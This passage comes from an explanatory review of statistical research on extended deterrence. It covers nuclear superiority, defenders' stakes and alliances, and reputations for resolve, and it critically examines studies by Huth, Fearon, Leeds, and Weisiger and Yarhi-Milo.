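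If superiority made no difference, an estimate as strong as Kroenig's original one should appear about 3 times in 1,000. After the correction the figure was 39 in 1,000, and after a further adjustment for the small number of groups it was 72, which misses the 5 percent threshold. (The draft's text gives the last figure as 0.7198, but its chart has 0.07198, which fits the other results.)

Higgins and colleagues also dispute several codings. Kroenig included France as a nuclear participant in the Berlin crisis of 1961, though his own data listed no French warheads that year. He coded the Soviet Union as the winner of the 1969 border conflict with China, although Chinese troops stayed on the disputed island. For the crises of 1999 and 2001, estimates of the Indian and Pakistani arsenals overlap so much that nobody can be sure which was larger. In a simulation, Higgins and colleagues found that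 giving each of their proposed changes a 5 percent chance of being right was enough to make the result statistically insignificant even at the 10 percent level. The corrected result was already close to that threshold, so this finding is less damaging than it sounds.

I find their point about conventional forces more damaging. The state with more nuclear weapons also had the stronger conventional forces in all but two of the pairs, the United States against the Soviet Union over Angola and over Afghanistan. A regression can separate the effects of nuclear and conventional superiority only by relying heavily on those two exceptions or on assumptions about cases that never occurred. A commentary from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, argues that conclusions about brinkmanship should depend on the few crises in which leaders took the greatest risks, and that Angola isn't one of them.

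Higgins and colleagues did find one factor that held up under most of their changes. States with an assured second-strike capability, meaning an arsenal that could survive an attack and retaliate, won more often. They rightly advise against drawing strong conclusions, since this result comes from the same 26 pairs. Those pairs leave out the Soviet Union and China over Vietnam, the one clear case of two nuclear powers among the 15.

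### Later arguments

The disagreement has continued partly because the two sides mean different things by "nuclear crisis." *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) argues that these crises work in several different ways, which would help explain why results depend on which cases researchers choose and how they code them. An average across crises as different as the Cuban Missile Crisis and a minor confrontation may not describe either one accurately.

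*Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises* makes a different argument against the skeptics. Rational governments would have no reason to watch the nuclear balance if superiority had no political value, yet recent research shows them constantly working to cancel out their rivals' advantages. But governments could be wrong about what they gain from superiority. They could also be preparing to limit the damage from a war, whether or not the weapons help them bargain.

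Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, argue that both camps have drawn conclusions their evidence can't support, because most studies don't deal adequately with selection effects. By Fearon's reasoning, if weak states give nuclear powers what they want before anyone makes an explicit threat, the threats researchers can count will mostly be aimed at states determined to refuse. Nuclear weapons would then appear useless for compellence even if they had produced many quiet concessions. Selection effects could also make larger arsenals look more useful than they are, if the states that have them start crises only when they expect to win.

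Ruiz and Preble (2026) renew the case against nuclear superiority in *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter*. They argue that supporters of superiority confuse deterrence with compellence and treat weapons built to prevent a catastrophe as tools for extracting concessions. The objection is fair, because the data set counts both kinds of success as victory. Answering it would require sorting the crises by each side's aim, which would leave even fewer than 26 pairs for each aim.

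## Do the defender's stakes and alliances make threats work?

A defender that cares more about its protégé should be more willing to fight for it, and a challenger that can see this should be easier to stop. In the 58 crises, defenders that traded heavily with the protégé or bordered it fought for it more often. But it is much less clear that their counterthreats worked better, and counterthreats may even have failed more often when the defender had a formal alliance with the protégé.

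### Stand-ins for interest

Researchers can't directly measure how much a defender cared about a protégé, such as Britain about Kuwait in 1961, so they use facts available for every crisis. Huth used three to measure the defender's interest: whether it had a military alliance with the protégé, what share of the protégé's imported weapons it supplied, and what share of its own foreign trade was with the protégé. Fearon added contiguity, a variable from a companion study. It equals 1 if the defender and protégé are neighbors or are separated by only a short stretch of water, and 0 otherwise.

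All four measures can mislead. The alliance variable records only whether an alliance exists, not how firm it is. It can't show whether Britain's commitment to Kuwait became stronger or weaker when the notes of June 1961 replaced an older commitment with a promise to help on request. The arms measure describes how much the protégé depends on the defender, not how much losing the protégé would hurt the defender. Trade comes closer to measuring that, but the total can hide the importance of a particular good. Kuwait supplied around half of Britain's oil but accounted for a far smaller share of Britain's total trade. Contiguity is 0 for every protégé the United States has defended in Asia.

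When a crisis had several defenders, Huth and Russett (1984) added up all the defenders' forces but measured ties only to the state that took the diplomatic lead.

Huth also measured the challenger's stakes, by whether it bordered the protégé, how many people lived in the protégé, and whether the protégé supplied it with strategic raw materials. Fearon objects that it isn't clear why these should count only for the challenger, since a populous protégé with useful minerals is valuable to the defender too. Huth and Russett had already noticed this problem in 1984. They wrote that Western Europe was worth more to the Western alliance prosperous and willing than it would have been to the Soviet Union conquered and devastated. But it was still valuable enough that the Soviet Union might have sacrificed more for it than it ever would have for Finland.

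This makes the effect of a valuable protégé hard to predict, even in theory. In the example from the first section, capitulation was worth 10 to the challenger and war was worth −20, so attacking was worthwhile if the chance of resistance was below one third. Suppose the challenger puts that chance at 0.3 and so plans to attack. If the protégé becomes twice as valuable to the challenger alone, the threshold rises to one half and attacking becomes more attractive. If the protégé also becomes twice as valuable to the defender, and the chance of resistance doubles to 0.6, the challenger holds back. A study that measured only the protégé's value could find that it helps deterrence, hurts it or has no effect.

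### Ties that mattered in 1984 but not in 1988

In their 54 crises, Huth and Russett found that deterrence was more likely to succeed when the defender and protégé had close economic and political ties. They found no systematic association between alliances and success. But when deterrence had failed, the alliance and the protégé's military value were the only factors associated with the defender's willingness to go to war. Russett's first study, in 1963, had similar results on how ties and alliances related to successful deterrence, though the two studies share some of their cases.

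Huth and Russett thought they might even be understating the effect of ties, because their indicators of ties were among those that fitted the underlying concept least well. Random errors would put some closely tied pairs among the loosely tied ones and vice versa, shrinking the difference between the groups. This argument is correct for random errors, but it doesn't cover an error like the one about oil, which will recur wherever a protégé supplies something that is cheap to buy but hard to replace.

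Huth's 1988 analysis did not reproduce the result from four years earlier. None of its six measures of the two sides' interests, three for each side, had an effect that he could distinguish from zero. Huth's explanation, as Fearon reports it, is that the later study also measured how the defender behaved during the crisis. Huth conjectured that a challenger learns more about the defender's interest from that behavior than from trade or arms figures.

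An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose that 20 defenders have high stakes and 20 have low stakes, and that a counterthreat works 80 percent of the time if the defender matches the challenger's military preparations and 40 percent of the time if it doesn't. Fifteen of the high-stakes defenders match the challenger, but only five of the low-stakes ones do. The high-stakes group then succeeds in 14 of 20 crises and the low-stakes group in 10 of 20. If a researcher compares only defenders that matched, both groups succeed 80 percent of the time, and stakes seem irrelevant even though they made defenders more likely to match and therefore to succeed. If Huth's conjecture is right, the 1988 result is compatible with stakes mattering a good deal.

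That probably isn't the whole explanation, though. Fearon published an equation that includes both of Huth's measures of crisis behavior along with the defender's four ties, and trade (coefficient 0.98, standard error 0.45) and arms transfers (0.41, standard error 0.19) are still statistically significant in it. Fearon's equation differs from Huth's in several ways, because it also accounts for earlier crises between the two sides and for minor powers challenging major ones. The list of crises had also changed since 1984. When an effect appears or disappears depending on what else is in the equation, the data usually contain too few cases to separate it from the factors that accompany it.

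### Fearon's comparison

Fearon then tested each measure against two outcomes, which neither earlier study had tried. He first checked whether it predicted that the defender would fight, using the 24 crises in which deterrence failed and the defender had to choose. He then checked whether it predicted that the counterthreat would work, using all 58 crises. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship.

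| Measure of the defender's interest | Correlation with the defender fighting (24 crises) | Correlation with deterrence success (58 crises) |
|---|---|---|
| Alliance | 0.17 | −0.12 |
| Contiguity | 0.44 | −0.17 |
| Trade | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| Arms transfers | −0.20 | 0.14 |

The two columns should agree on the conventional view, but Fearon's selection argument implies that they should disagree. Alliance and contiguity fit his argument, since both were associated with defenders that were more likely to fight for the protégé but whose threats worked less often. Arms transfers also fit it, in the opposite direction. Defenders that had supplied more of the protégé's weapons were less likely to fight for it, but their threats worked more often, presumably because the challengers they attracted were less determined.

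This pattern rests on small samples. With 24 cases, a correlation has to be about 0.40 to be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level, so only contiguity and trade qualify in the first column. With 58 cases it has to be about 0.26, and nothing in the second column comes close. The alliance figure of 0.17 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.25 to 0.54. And if the signs in each pair were as likely to agree as to disagree, at least three of the four pairs would still disagree 5 times in 16.

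The better evidence is in the equation with the control variables, where the coefficient for an alliance is −7.27 with a standard error of 3.33, which is statistically significant at the 5 percent level. Taken literally, this coefficient would divide the defender's odds of success by about 1,400, turning an even chance into less than one in a thousand. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from dividing the odds by about two to dividing them by nearly a million. The estimate is implausibly large for the effect of a treaty. Logit tends to produce such estimates when it fits many coefficients (here nine and a constant) to few cases. The equation therefore offers some support for the claim that allied defenders' threats failed more often, but almost no information about how much more often.

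Contiguity is also negative in that equation, at −2.11, but its standard error is 1.75 and it could easily be zero.

### Why trade and arms behave differently

The results for trade fit the conventional view better than Fearon's. When trade is higher, the defender is more likely to fight, and the threat is also more likely to succeed if other factors are held constant. Each additional unit on the trade scale multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7. Fearon tentatively explained this by suggesting that challengers overlook trade when they choose whom to threaten.

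Signorino and Tarar also found that a defender was more willing to fight for a protégé that made up more of its trade. In their model, trade affects the challenger's decision only by changing its estimate of how likely the defender is to resist. Trade can therefore deter the challenger, which conflicts with the result that challengers overlook it. The two results could both be right if challengers pay little attention to trade before a crisis but study the defender more closely once it has made a counterthreat. This is speculation, but a historian could check it by looking at whether, and when, challengers' own assessments mention the defender's trade.

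The result for arms is also odd because it isn't obvious why a government would send weapons to a protégé and then abandon it. Fearon suggests that arms can be an easier substitute for a real commitment, and he cites three cases in which arms transfers had been high and the defender did not fight: Portugal over Goa in 1961, Spain over Western Sahara in 1975, and the Soviet Union over Vietnam in 1979. Signorino and Tarar found the same association and likewise concluded that neither a challenger nor a protégé should read large arms deliveries as a promise to fight.

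Two of Fearon's three examples, Portuguese Goa and Spanish Western Sahara, don't fit that explanation well. A colony gets its weapons from its ruler whether or not the ruler plans to defend it, so a high score in these cases may just identify colonies that their rulers could no longer hold. With only 24 failures in the data, a couple of cases like these could account for much of a correlation of −0.20. The Soviet Union and Vietnam fit Fearon's explanation better.

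In Signorino and Tarar's estimates, challengers also valued war less against a protégé that the defender had armed more heavily, an effect that a simple correlation would miss. Arms deliveries therefore seem to make the defender less likely to come to the protégé's aid, but also make the protégé harder to beat. A protégé offered weapons in place of troops would need to know which effect was larger, and the estimates are too imprecise to settle that. The effect on the challenger is −0.86 with a standard error of 0.49, which is not significant at the 5 percent level.

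### Allied defenders and determined challengers

Signorino and Tarar estimated that an alliance made both the defender and the challenger more willing to fight. It raised the defender's value for war by 13.46 (standard error 7.68) and the challenger's by 12.68 (standard error 5.26).

They applied these estimates to their three imaginary crises, in which the defender is weak, somewhat stronger, and slightly stronger than the challenger.

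| Scenario | Success without an alliance | Success with one | War without an alliance | War with one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| Low | 0 | 0 | 0.96 | 1 |
| Moderate | 0.76 | 0 | 0.24 | 1 |

On these figures, signing a treaty would be a serious mistake. In the moderate scenario, a defender that usually succeeds would always end up at war if it signed one.

In the moderate scenario, the alliance lowers the probability of successful deterrence from 0.76 to 0 entirely by making the challenger more willing to go to war. The published coefficients make it possible to remove that effect and keep the alliance's effect on the defender. The treaty would then change nothing, because the defender was already certain to fight without it, and deterrence would still succeed about three times in four. In the other two scenarios, the challenger prefers even a certain war to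 the status quo, so a more credible defender can't deter it and can only replace a capitulation with a war.

A treaty should make war less attractive to the state it is aimed at, because it adds a better-prepared opponent. Signorino and Tarar suspect that the table shows the opposite because of a selection effect, which seems right. If so, the table describes the kind of challenger that allied defenders meet in crises, and it doesn't predict what would happen if a defender signed a treaty while its challenger stayed the same.

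Signorino and Tarar consider a rival version of the selection argument, which they take from the political scientist Alastair Smith. In this version, challengers may target an allied state only when they expect its ally to break its promise to defend it. The crises in the data would then contain an unusual number of unreliable allies, and allied defenders should fight less often than their treaties suggest. Signorino and Tarar reject this because they found that an alliance makes the defender more likely to fight, so challengers would have to be miscalculating repeatedly. However, the evidence against Smith's version isn't strong. Their estimate for the defender narrowly misses statistical significance at the 5 percent level, and Fearon's simple correlation of 0.17 is compatible with no relationship. The two versions could also each be true of different crises.

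### Interests in the region

The measures so far describe ties between a defender and one protégé, but a great power may care about a place for reasons that have little to do with the place itself. The United States hardly traded with Laos in 1961, but it cared a good deal about who controlled Southeast Asia.

In *The sources of threat credibility in extended deterrence* (2001), the political scientist Vesna Danilovic compared two accounts of what makes a threat believable. The first, which had shaped much of the writing on strategy, holds that a government can make a threat credible through its tactics, by letting the risk of war rise or by ensuring that backing down would hurt it. The second holds that a threat is credible when the defender has a real interest in what is at stake, and that signaling can't do much to make up for a weak interest. She tested both on deterrence by major powers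 from 1895 to 1985, measuring the defender's *inherent credibility* by its interests in the region of the dispute. These interests had strong and statistically significant effects on whether crises arose and on how they ended.

Danilovic (2002) argues at length in *When the stakes are high* that a major power's interests limit how much other factors can matter, including those that earlier research emphasized. One reason to expect this is that, under the challenger's decision rule, a defender's military strength deters very little if the challenger doesn't expect it to fight. Strength makes war worse for the challenger, but the challenger multiplies the value of war by the chance that the defender will fight. Suppose again that capitulation is worth 10. If the chance of resistance is 2 percent, making war twice as bad, from −20 to −40, lowers the value of attacking only from 9.4 to 9.0. If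 the chance is 40 percent, the same change lowers it from −2 to −10.

A large effect of regional interests doesn't show that interests predict outcomes better than power does, because power could have an equally large effect. A fair comparison would put both in the same equation and measure them about equally well, which is difficult because interests are much harder to measure than troops. Danilovic also treats the global balance of power as one source of major powers' stakes in a dispute, so her argument doesn't simply set interests against power.

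The regional measure also has a weakness, since it can't distinguish between two protégés in the same area, even if the defender would fight for one and abandon the other. A challenger choosing its target often cares most about which one the defender would fight for.

Danilovic's finding is also a problem for Fearon's argument. Regional interests are visible before a crisis, so by his reasoning they should prevent challenges but make the remaining counterthreats fail more often. If strong interests helped at both stages, as inherent credibility implies, then challengers selected themselves less thoroughly than he supposes. But the two studies may describe different kinds of challenger, since 20 of Fearon's 58 crises involve a minor power challenging a major one, while Danilovic studies major powers. Comparing both stages on the same cases would help.

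*Conceptual and selection bias issues in deterrence* finds that alliances predict behavior better than researchers had assumed, but this does not necessarily mean that alliances help deterrence. For example, an alliance would be an excellent predictor of war if allied defenders nearly always fought and their challengers nearly always attacked.

### Do alliances keep disputes from starting?

Researchers usually test whether a treaty prevents challenges by taking every ordered pair of states in every year, including years without disputes, and checking whether the first state started a militarized dispute with the second.

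Evidence of this kind predates the debate over the 58 crises. Huth and Russett cite a 1982 paper by Siverson and Tennefoss, which found that minor powers with a major-power ally were less likely to be threatened than those without one, and that threats against them were less likely to end in war. The second finding would be surprising if only the most determined challengers threatened allied states. Huth and Russett considered the group of studies that includes this paper "hardly definitive" because of questionable choices about cases and measurement.

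The evidence may be muddled partly because researchers counted very different treaties as alliances. In *Do Alliances Deter Aggression?*, Leeds (2003) sorted them by what they oblige the signatories to do. Treaties made disputes less likely if they committed an ally to help the target of an attack. They made disputes more likely if they promised a potential challenger help with an attack, or promised that an outside power would not intervene.

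An alliance's effect on the challenger's decision depends on what the ally has promised, so a study that records only whether alliances exist would miss it. A defensive treaty raises the chance that somebody will resist, while a promise of neutrality lowers it. In the running example, the challenger gains from attacking if the chance of resistance is below one third. It holds back at 40 percent but attacks if a neutrality treaty cuts the chance to 20 percent. An offensive ally makes war less bad for the challenger. If it changes the value of war from −20 to −5, the threshold rises to two thirds and the challenger attacks even with a 40 percent chance of resistance. In August 1939 Germany faced a British and French commitment to Poland, but it signed a nonaggression pact with the Soviet Union and invaded Poland nine days later.

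The alliances coded in the 58 crises are between the defender and the protégé, so they are mostly of the kind that Leeds found to prevent disputes. The difference between defensive and offensive treaties therefore doesn't explain why alliances have a negative effect during crises but a preventive effect before them.

Johnson and Leeds (2011) likewise concluded that defensive pacts made attacks on their members less likely, and they found no sign that the pacts made members more aggressive toward other states. But Kenwick, Vasquez and Powers (2015) compared conflict before and after states formed alliances and questioned whether defensive treaties deter at all. Leeds and Johnson defended their finding in a reply, arguing that this comparison was a poor test of it.

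Much of this dispute is about which comparison to make, and an example with invented figures shows why the choice is difficult. Suppose a state normally faces a 2 percent chance of a dispute each year. A neighbor starts making claims, and the chance rises to 10 percent. The state then signs a treaty with an ally, which halves the chance to 5 percent. A researcher who compares the quiet years with the years after the treaty sees the risk rise from 2 to 5 percent and wrongly concludes that the alliance provoked the neighbor. A researcher who compares the state with unallied states that have no such neighbor makes the same mistake. Researchers can see that the treaty helped only by comparing the state with others that faced the same danger without an ally.

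The error can also go the other way and make treaties look more effective than they are. A careful great power may avoid promising anything to a state likely to drag it into a war. In that case, the states with treaties were already safe, and the treaties did not cause the calm. Researchers can control for factors they can measure, such as distance, relative strength and past disputes, but not for a threat that both governments knew about and that never became public.

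The course notes *Alliances and War* call the question unsettled. Their logit regression on yearly data for pairs of states, drawn from one of the most complete collections of alliance treaties, shows no significant relationship in either direction. A classroom exercise can't overturn a research article, but it suggests that any effect is not large enough to show up in every reasonable analysis. Of the findings discussed here, Leeds's distinction between types of treaty seems the most solid, because it explains why studies that lump them together get weak or contradictory results. The size of the preventive effect is much less certain.

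### Fewer challenges and more wars

An alliance that deters challengers can still be followed by more wars. This follows from the worked example of 100 potential challengers, ten of which attack whatever happens. Suppose a treaty makes the defender 70 percent likely to resist, up from 30 percent.

| What happens to the 100 potential challengers | Resistance 30% likely | Resistance 70% likely |
|---|---|---|
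| Make no challenge | 20 | 77 |
| Challenge and meet no resistance | 56 | 7 |
| Challenge and back down after a counterthreat | 21 | 9 |
| Challenge and end up at war | 3 | 7 |

The treaty prevents 57 challenges and cuts the number of challengers that meet no resistance from 56 to 7. It also more than doubles the number of wars, because the defender fights seven of the ten determined states instead of three. As before, the firmer defender's counterthreats succeed less often.

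A study's conclusion here would depend on which events it examined. A study of disputes would find that alliances deter. A study of wars would find that they provoke, even though the treaty made no challenger more hostile. A study of crises, like Huth and Russett's, would find that allied defenders succeed less often with their threats and fight more often, which is roughly what the 58 cases show.

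The extra wars appear in the example because the ten determined states attack at any level of resistance. If some of them would give up once resistance became nearly certain, or if the treaty brought enough troops to make the war look unwinnable, wars could fall along with challenges. Gartzke and Kagotani found that troops on an ally's own territory were associated with fewer challenges, so what the defender adds to a treaty probably matters too. But once a government has been challenged, its treaty is unlikely to do much more to make the challenger back down.

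## Does the defender's conduct matter, before and during the crisis?

During a crisis, a government can choose how many troops to send and what to offer in talks, but it can't build up trade with its protégé or change how it behaved in earlier crises. If it gave way the last time it faced the same challenger, the challenger may expect it to give way again.

In 1988, Huth found that a defender's past conduct and its conduct during the crisis both mattered. His result for past conduct depended on a misleading comparison, but later researchers with far more data have found that states that back down face more challenges afterward. His result for conduct during the crisis has held up better, though it is hard to tell how much of it is causal.

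### Put-downs, stalemates and defeats

According to Fearon, Huth classified each defender's last confrontation with any state and, separately, its last confrontation with the current challenger as one of three types. In a *diplomatic put-down*, the defender had bullied its opponent into backing down. In a *diplomatic defeat*, the defender had retreated under pressure and conceded the main issues to avoid a fight. In a *stalemate*, the defender had bargained without bullying or caving in, but the dispute remained unresolved.

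He expected confrontations with the current challenger to matter more, because the political scientist Robert Jervis had argued that events influence leaders most when they experience them firsthand. He also expected threats to fail more often after a put-down, because a challenger that had retreated once would be determined not to do it again, and after a defeat, because a challenger that had got its way would doubt the defender's next threat. He thought Britain and France had damaged their credibility in this way at Munich. He conjectured that a stalemate would help the defender next time.

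All of this seemed to hold except the expected benefit of a stalemate. A defender's conduct toward other states made no detectable difference, but its threats worked less often if it had bullied the current challenger or given in to it. Winning too roughly and giving in would therefore both make it harder for a defender to deter the same challenger later.

Fearon showed that the figures don't support this reading. Huth had given each crisis a 1 for the type of confrontation that came before it and a 0 for the other two types. If the two states had never had a crisis, all three scores were 0. The coefficient for a put-down therefore compares crises that followed a put-down with crises between states that had no earlier crisis, not with crises that followed the other two types of confrontation.

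If threats worked in nine of ten first encounters but in only five of ten later ones, regardless of how the previous encounter ended, all three types would have negative coefficients of the same size. A researcher who looked only at put-downs would wrongly conclude that bullying backfires, and one who looked only at defeats would wrongly conclude that yielding does.

The real coefficients come from an equation that also includes the balance of forces and the defender's current behavior.

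| Last crisis with the same challenger | Coefficient | Standard error | Odds of success, compared with a first encounter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put-down | −2.32 | 1.12 | Divided by about 10 |
| Stalemate | −1.21 | 1.09 | Divided by about 3 |
| Diplomatic defeat | −3.01 | 1.44 | Divided by about 20 |

All three coefficients are negative, including the one for stalemates. They differ in size, so Fearon tested whether chance could explain the differences. If the type of earlier crisis had no effect, coefficients this far apart would appear about one time in three.

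A defender's earlier conduct may still matter. Dividing the odds by 20 instead of 3 would be a big difference, but there are too few crises of each type to tell whether it is real. Huth's preferred equation also made the problem harder to notice by leaving out the stalemate variable, which put stalemates into the same comparison group as first encounters.

### Two failures in 18 first encounters

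Whether the challenger and defender had faced each other in an earlier crisis made a much clearer difference. The defender's threat failed in only 2 of the 18 first encounters. For the other 40 crises, Fearon's article lists 18 failures, or 45 percent, but 18 must be the number of successes. The data contain 24 failures, so if 2 were in first encounters, the other 22 were in these 40 crises.

| | Threat worked | Threat failed | Failure rate |
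|---|---|---|---|
| First encounter | 16 | 2 | 11% |
| Earlier crisis between the two | 18 | 22 | 55% |

The error makes Fearon's finding look weaker than it is. With the corrected figures, a gap this large would arise by chance about twice in 1,000 samples if the crises were independent. They aren't entirely independent, because many states appear in several crises.

Fearon then replaced the three types with a single variable for any earlier crisis. Controlling for the local balance, the status of the two sides and the defender's current behavior, he found that the odds of success were about one-seventh as high if there had been an earlier crisis (coefficient −1.91, standard error 0.97). When he also controlled for the defender's ties to the protégé, they were about one-fifteenth as high (−2.72, standard error 1.34). Both estimates are barely statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

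Fearon attributes the pattern to selection, since a challenger that comes back after one crisis expects resistance and has decided to risk it. But some pairs of states may have more serious disputes than others. Competing claims to the same province, for example, can cause a first crisis and also make the challenger hard to stop in the second, even if neither government learned anything from the first. Crisis outcomes alone aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

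A threat can still work after an earlier crisis between the same challenger and defender. Seven of the 24 post-1945 crises in Fearon's list repeat an earlier pairing, and the threat worked in five of them. The United States deterred the Soviet Union over Turkey and Berlin after deterring it over Iran, and Britain deterred Guatemala over Belize in both 1975 and 1977. The two failures were North Vietnam's challenge to South Vietnam, which followed its challenge to Laos, and Turkey's challenge over Cyprus in 1974. Threats worked in nine of the other 17 crises. This is only a rough check on Fearon's result, because his variable also counts earlier crises outside the list and most of the successful repeats had a nuclear-armed defender.

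### Do opponents remember a retreat?

*Reputation and Status as Motives for War* (Dafoe, Renshon and Huth, 2014) defines a *reputation for resolve* as a reputation for not backing down in a certain class of disputes. It consists of what other governments believe about a state based on its past actions.

Leaders worry that their conduct in one crisis will affect how opponents treat them in later ones. In 1975, shortly after the American defeat in Vietnam, Cambodian forces seized the American container ship Mayaguez. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2015) write in *Revisiting Reputation* that President Ford's administration responded aggressively to demonstrate American resolve. Dafoe and colleagues describe statistical evidence of the same concern from Todd Sechser, who found that states are more likely to resist demands from opponents they will probably face again, such as powerful neighbors and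 states with a history of aggression.

But several scholars have argued that leaders spend lives and money on reputations that their opponents ignore. In a 1996 book, Jonathan Mercer drew on psychology to argue that leaders attribute an opponent's retreat to the circumstances of the crisis, not to the opponent's character. Leaders dislike it when an opponent stands firm, so they attribute its firmness to its character. On Mercer's theory, a state can therefore earn a reputation for toughness but not for weakness.

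Daryl Press reached a similar conclusion about retreats in 2005, after studying how Nazi leaders in the 1930s and American policymakers in the Cold War predicted what their opponents would do. According to Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, he found no evidence that they relied on the opponent's record of backing down, and he concluded that power and interests explained their behavior much better. If he is right about the Nazi leaders, Munich is a poor example of lost credibility.

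Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo have two good replies. The first is that a state's past conduct is evidence of its interests. A government that has watched a rival give up several colonies may conclude that the rival doesn't care much about colonies. Years later, its officials may say that the rival has little at stake without mentioning the retreats that persuaded them. Press acknowledged this possibility but gave much more attention to direct references to past crises.

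They also reply that everyone knows about a past retreat before a new crisis begins, so its main effect should be on whether somebody starts one. Once the crisis is under way, leaders discuss the latest troop movements and messages.

Before Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, its foreign minister, Nicanor Costa Méndez, believed that Britain had preferred deals to force since the Suez crisis of 1956, with Rhodesia as the most recent example. The Argentine junta therefore expected no military response. According to Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, the discussion of Britain's past came before the invasion, so a researcher who examined only the weeks between the invasion and the arrival of the British task force would find no direct evidence that reputation mattered.

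Britain did fight, so the junta had drawn the wrong lesson. The case is good evidence that governments learn from one another's retreats, but also that they can badly misjudge which disputes are alike.

### How much one retreat reveals

Mercer also argues that people tend to fit new evidence to what they already believe, which he sees as a problem for theories that assume rational leaders. Dafoe and colleagues reply that rational observers do the same, because what they should learn from a retreat depends on their other beliefs about the dispute.

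Backing down does less damage to a state's reputation for resolve when observers think a resolute state would probably have backed down too. Suppose two governments watch a third back down. Each had put the chance that it was resolute at 50 percent, and both think an irresolute state would have backed down in this dispute 80 percent of the time. The first government thinks a resolute state would have done so only 10 percent of the time. By Bayes's rule, its estimate of the chance of resolve should fall to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.8), or about 11 percent. The second government thinks the issue was so minor that even a resolute state would have backed down 70 percent of the time, so its estimate should fall only to 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.8), or about 47 percent.

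How much inaction damages a state's reputation depends on what others think the state has promised. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of the Senkaku or Diaoyu islands, which both Japan and China claim. Failing to defend the islands would damage the American reputation for resolve if China or other states think the American commitment to Japan covers them, but the United States would lose little if nobody thinks so.

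This can explain why Mercer and Press found so few leaders who drew conclusions from a retreat, since the retreats they studied may have had obvious excuses. It also makes the theory that reputation matters harder to refute, because its supporters can always say that the observers thought the dispute was special. A better test is to look at many retreats and see whether challenges follow.

### More challenges after backing down

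Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo used a data set of 2,332 militarized incidents between 1816 and 2001. For each pair of states in each year, they asked whether the first state started a dispute with the second. A state acquired a bad reputation if it gave way in a dispute without using force, and a good one if it used force and won. They left out ambiguous outcomes, such as that of the Yom Kippur War of 1973, which Egypt lost militarily but in which it showed that it was willing to fight a stronger opponent. Each reputation score starts at 1 in the year after the event and falls by 0.1 a year until it reaches zero.

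States that had yielded the year before were more than two and a half times as likely to be challenged as states that had not yielded in ten years. Some of this difference arises because a few states are involved in many disputes and so have more chances both to yield and to be challenged. The risk was still more than double after controlling for the number of recent disputes. The result also held with a different source of crisis data, and when comparing each pair of states only with itself over time.

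A recent victory was associated with the opposite effect. States that had fought and won the year before were about one-third less likely to face a challenge than states with no such victory in the past decade.

The effect was not limited to the original opponent. When Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo excluded the challenger that had forced the retreat from their analysis, the remaining states were still about 60 percent more likely to challenge a state that had just yielded. This conflicts with Huth's finding that only encounters with the same challenger matter, although he measured whether a threat succeeded and they measured whether a dispute began. They also found that replacing the leader who had backed down did not restore a state's reputation.

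The effect of giving way depended heavily on the type of dispute. A state that had given way in a territorial dispute the year before was more than 15 times as likely to face a new territorial challenge as one that had not done so in ten years. Giving way over other issues had a much smaller effect on territorial challenges, and that effect narrowly missed statistical significance.

The figure of 15 probably overstates the effect of reputation. Only states that have been in a territorial dispute can have given way in one, but the comparison group includes states that had no such disputes. Some of the difference may therefore arise because states with contested borders keep having disputes over them, whatever their reputation. Fearon found a similar mistake in Huth's analysis. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo guarded against this problem in their main result by repeating the analysis with only those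 states that had been in a dispute during the previous decade.

The main result has a different weakness. A state may retreat because it is temporarily weak, perhaps after a coup or during a financial crisis. Neighbors who see that weakness might challenge the state whether or not it had just retreated. Comparing each pair of states with itself over time controls for permanent differences between pairs, but not for temporary weakness. The doubled risk is therefore good evidence that challenges are more likely after a retreat, but weaker evidence that a government could have prevented them by standing firm.

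Other statistical studies partly disagree. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo cite Joseph Grieco's finding that states that had failed to use force in past crises faced more challenges from the same opponent, but states that had lost past crises faced fewer. Perhaps a challenger that has won has less left to demand. They also cite Danilovic's finding that a defender's interests predict successful extended deterrence better than its reputation does.

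### Being challenged again and being disbelieved

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo counted new disputes, while Huth counted threats that failed once a crisis had begun. People who warn that a retreat will destroy a state's credibility often mean that it will lead to both, but because of selection effects, one can occur without the other.

The earlier example of 100 potential challengers shows how much they can differ. Suppose that a retreat lowers the expected chance of resistance from 70 to 30 percent. The number of challengers then rises from 23 to 80, which leaves the protégés much worse off. But most of the new challengers are opportunists, so the share that a counterthreat would stop also rises, from 56 to 87.5 percent. A researcher who looked only at crises might conclude that the retreat had improved the defender's credibility.

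So the 58 crises could show no harm from backing down even if the harm was large. Equally, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's result doesn't show that a state's threats stop working in crises after it has yielded. Any given challenger will still find an attack more attractive if it thinks the defender is less resolved, but a defender that has yielded will also face different challengers.

Fearon's theory implies that even a diplomatic defeat should make later challengers expect more resistance, because the defender resisted at first. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's finding that states that give way face more challenges appears to conflict with this, but they grouped together all states that yielded without using force, whether or not they had first made a counterthreat. Comparing states that resisted before yielding with those that gave in at once would directly test Fearon's claim.

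Backing down can also change how a state behaves later. Danilovic and Clare found that among long-standing rivals, states that had backed down were more likely to start a later dispute, as if to repair their reputations. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo allowed for this by counting a dispute as a challenge to a state only when the other state moved first.

### Matching the challenger and leaving it a way out

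A defender can't change its past once a crisis has begun, so how it should respond is the more practical question. Huth recorded one aspect of the defender's military response and one of its diplomacy.

Under *tit-for-tat*, the defender makes military preparations in proportion to the challenger's. If the challenger moves two divisions to the border, the defender moves about two, rather than none or six. In 1937, Japan sent about as many troops to the Amur River as the Soviet Union had in the area. This fits the description, although Signorino and Tarar discuss it as an example of the local balance of forces.

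A defender using *firm-but-flexible* diplomacy refuses the main demand but offers some compromise. In a hypothetical version of the Kuwait crisis, Britain might tell Iraq that Kuwait's independence is not negotiable but offer to help settle the border. With a bullying strategy, Britain would demand that Qasim publicly renounce his claim. With a conciliatory one, it would press Kuwait to give him some of what he wanted.

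Huth concluded that this kind of reciprocity, in diplomacy and in military action, contributed strongly to successful deterrence. Fearon kept both variables in his own equations, and their coefficients are positive in every one.

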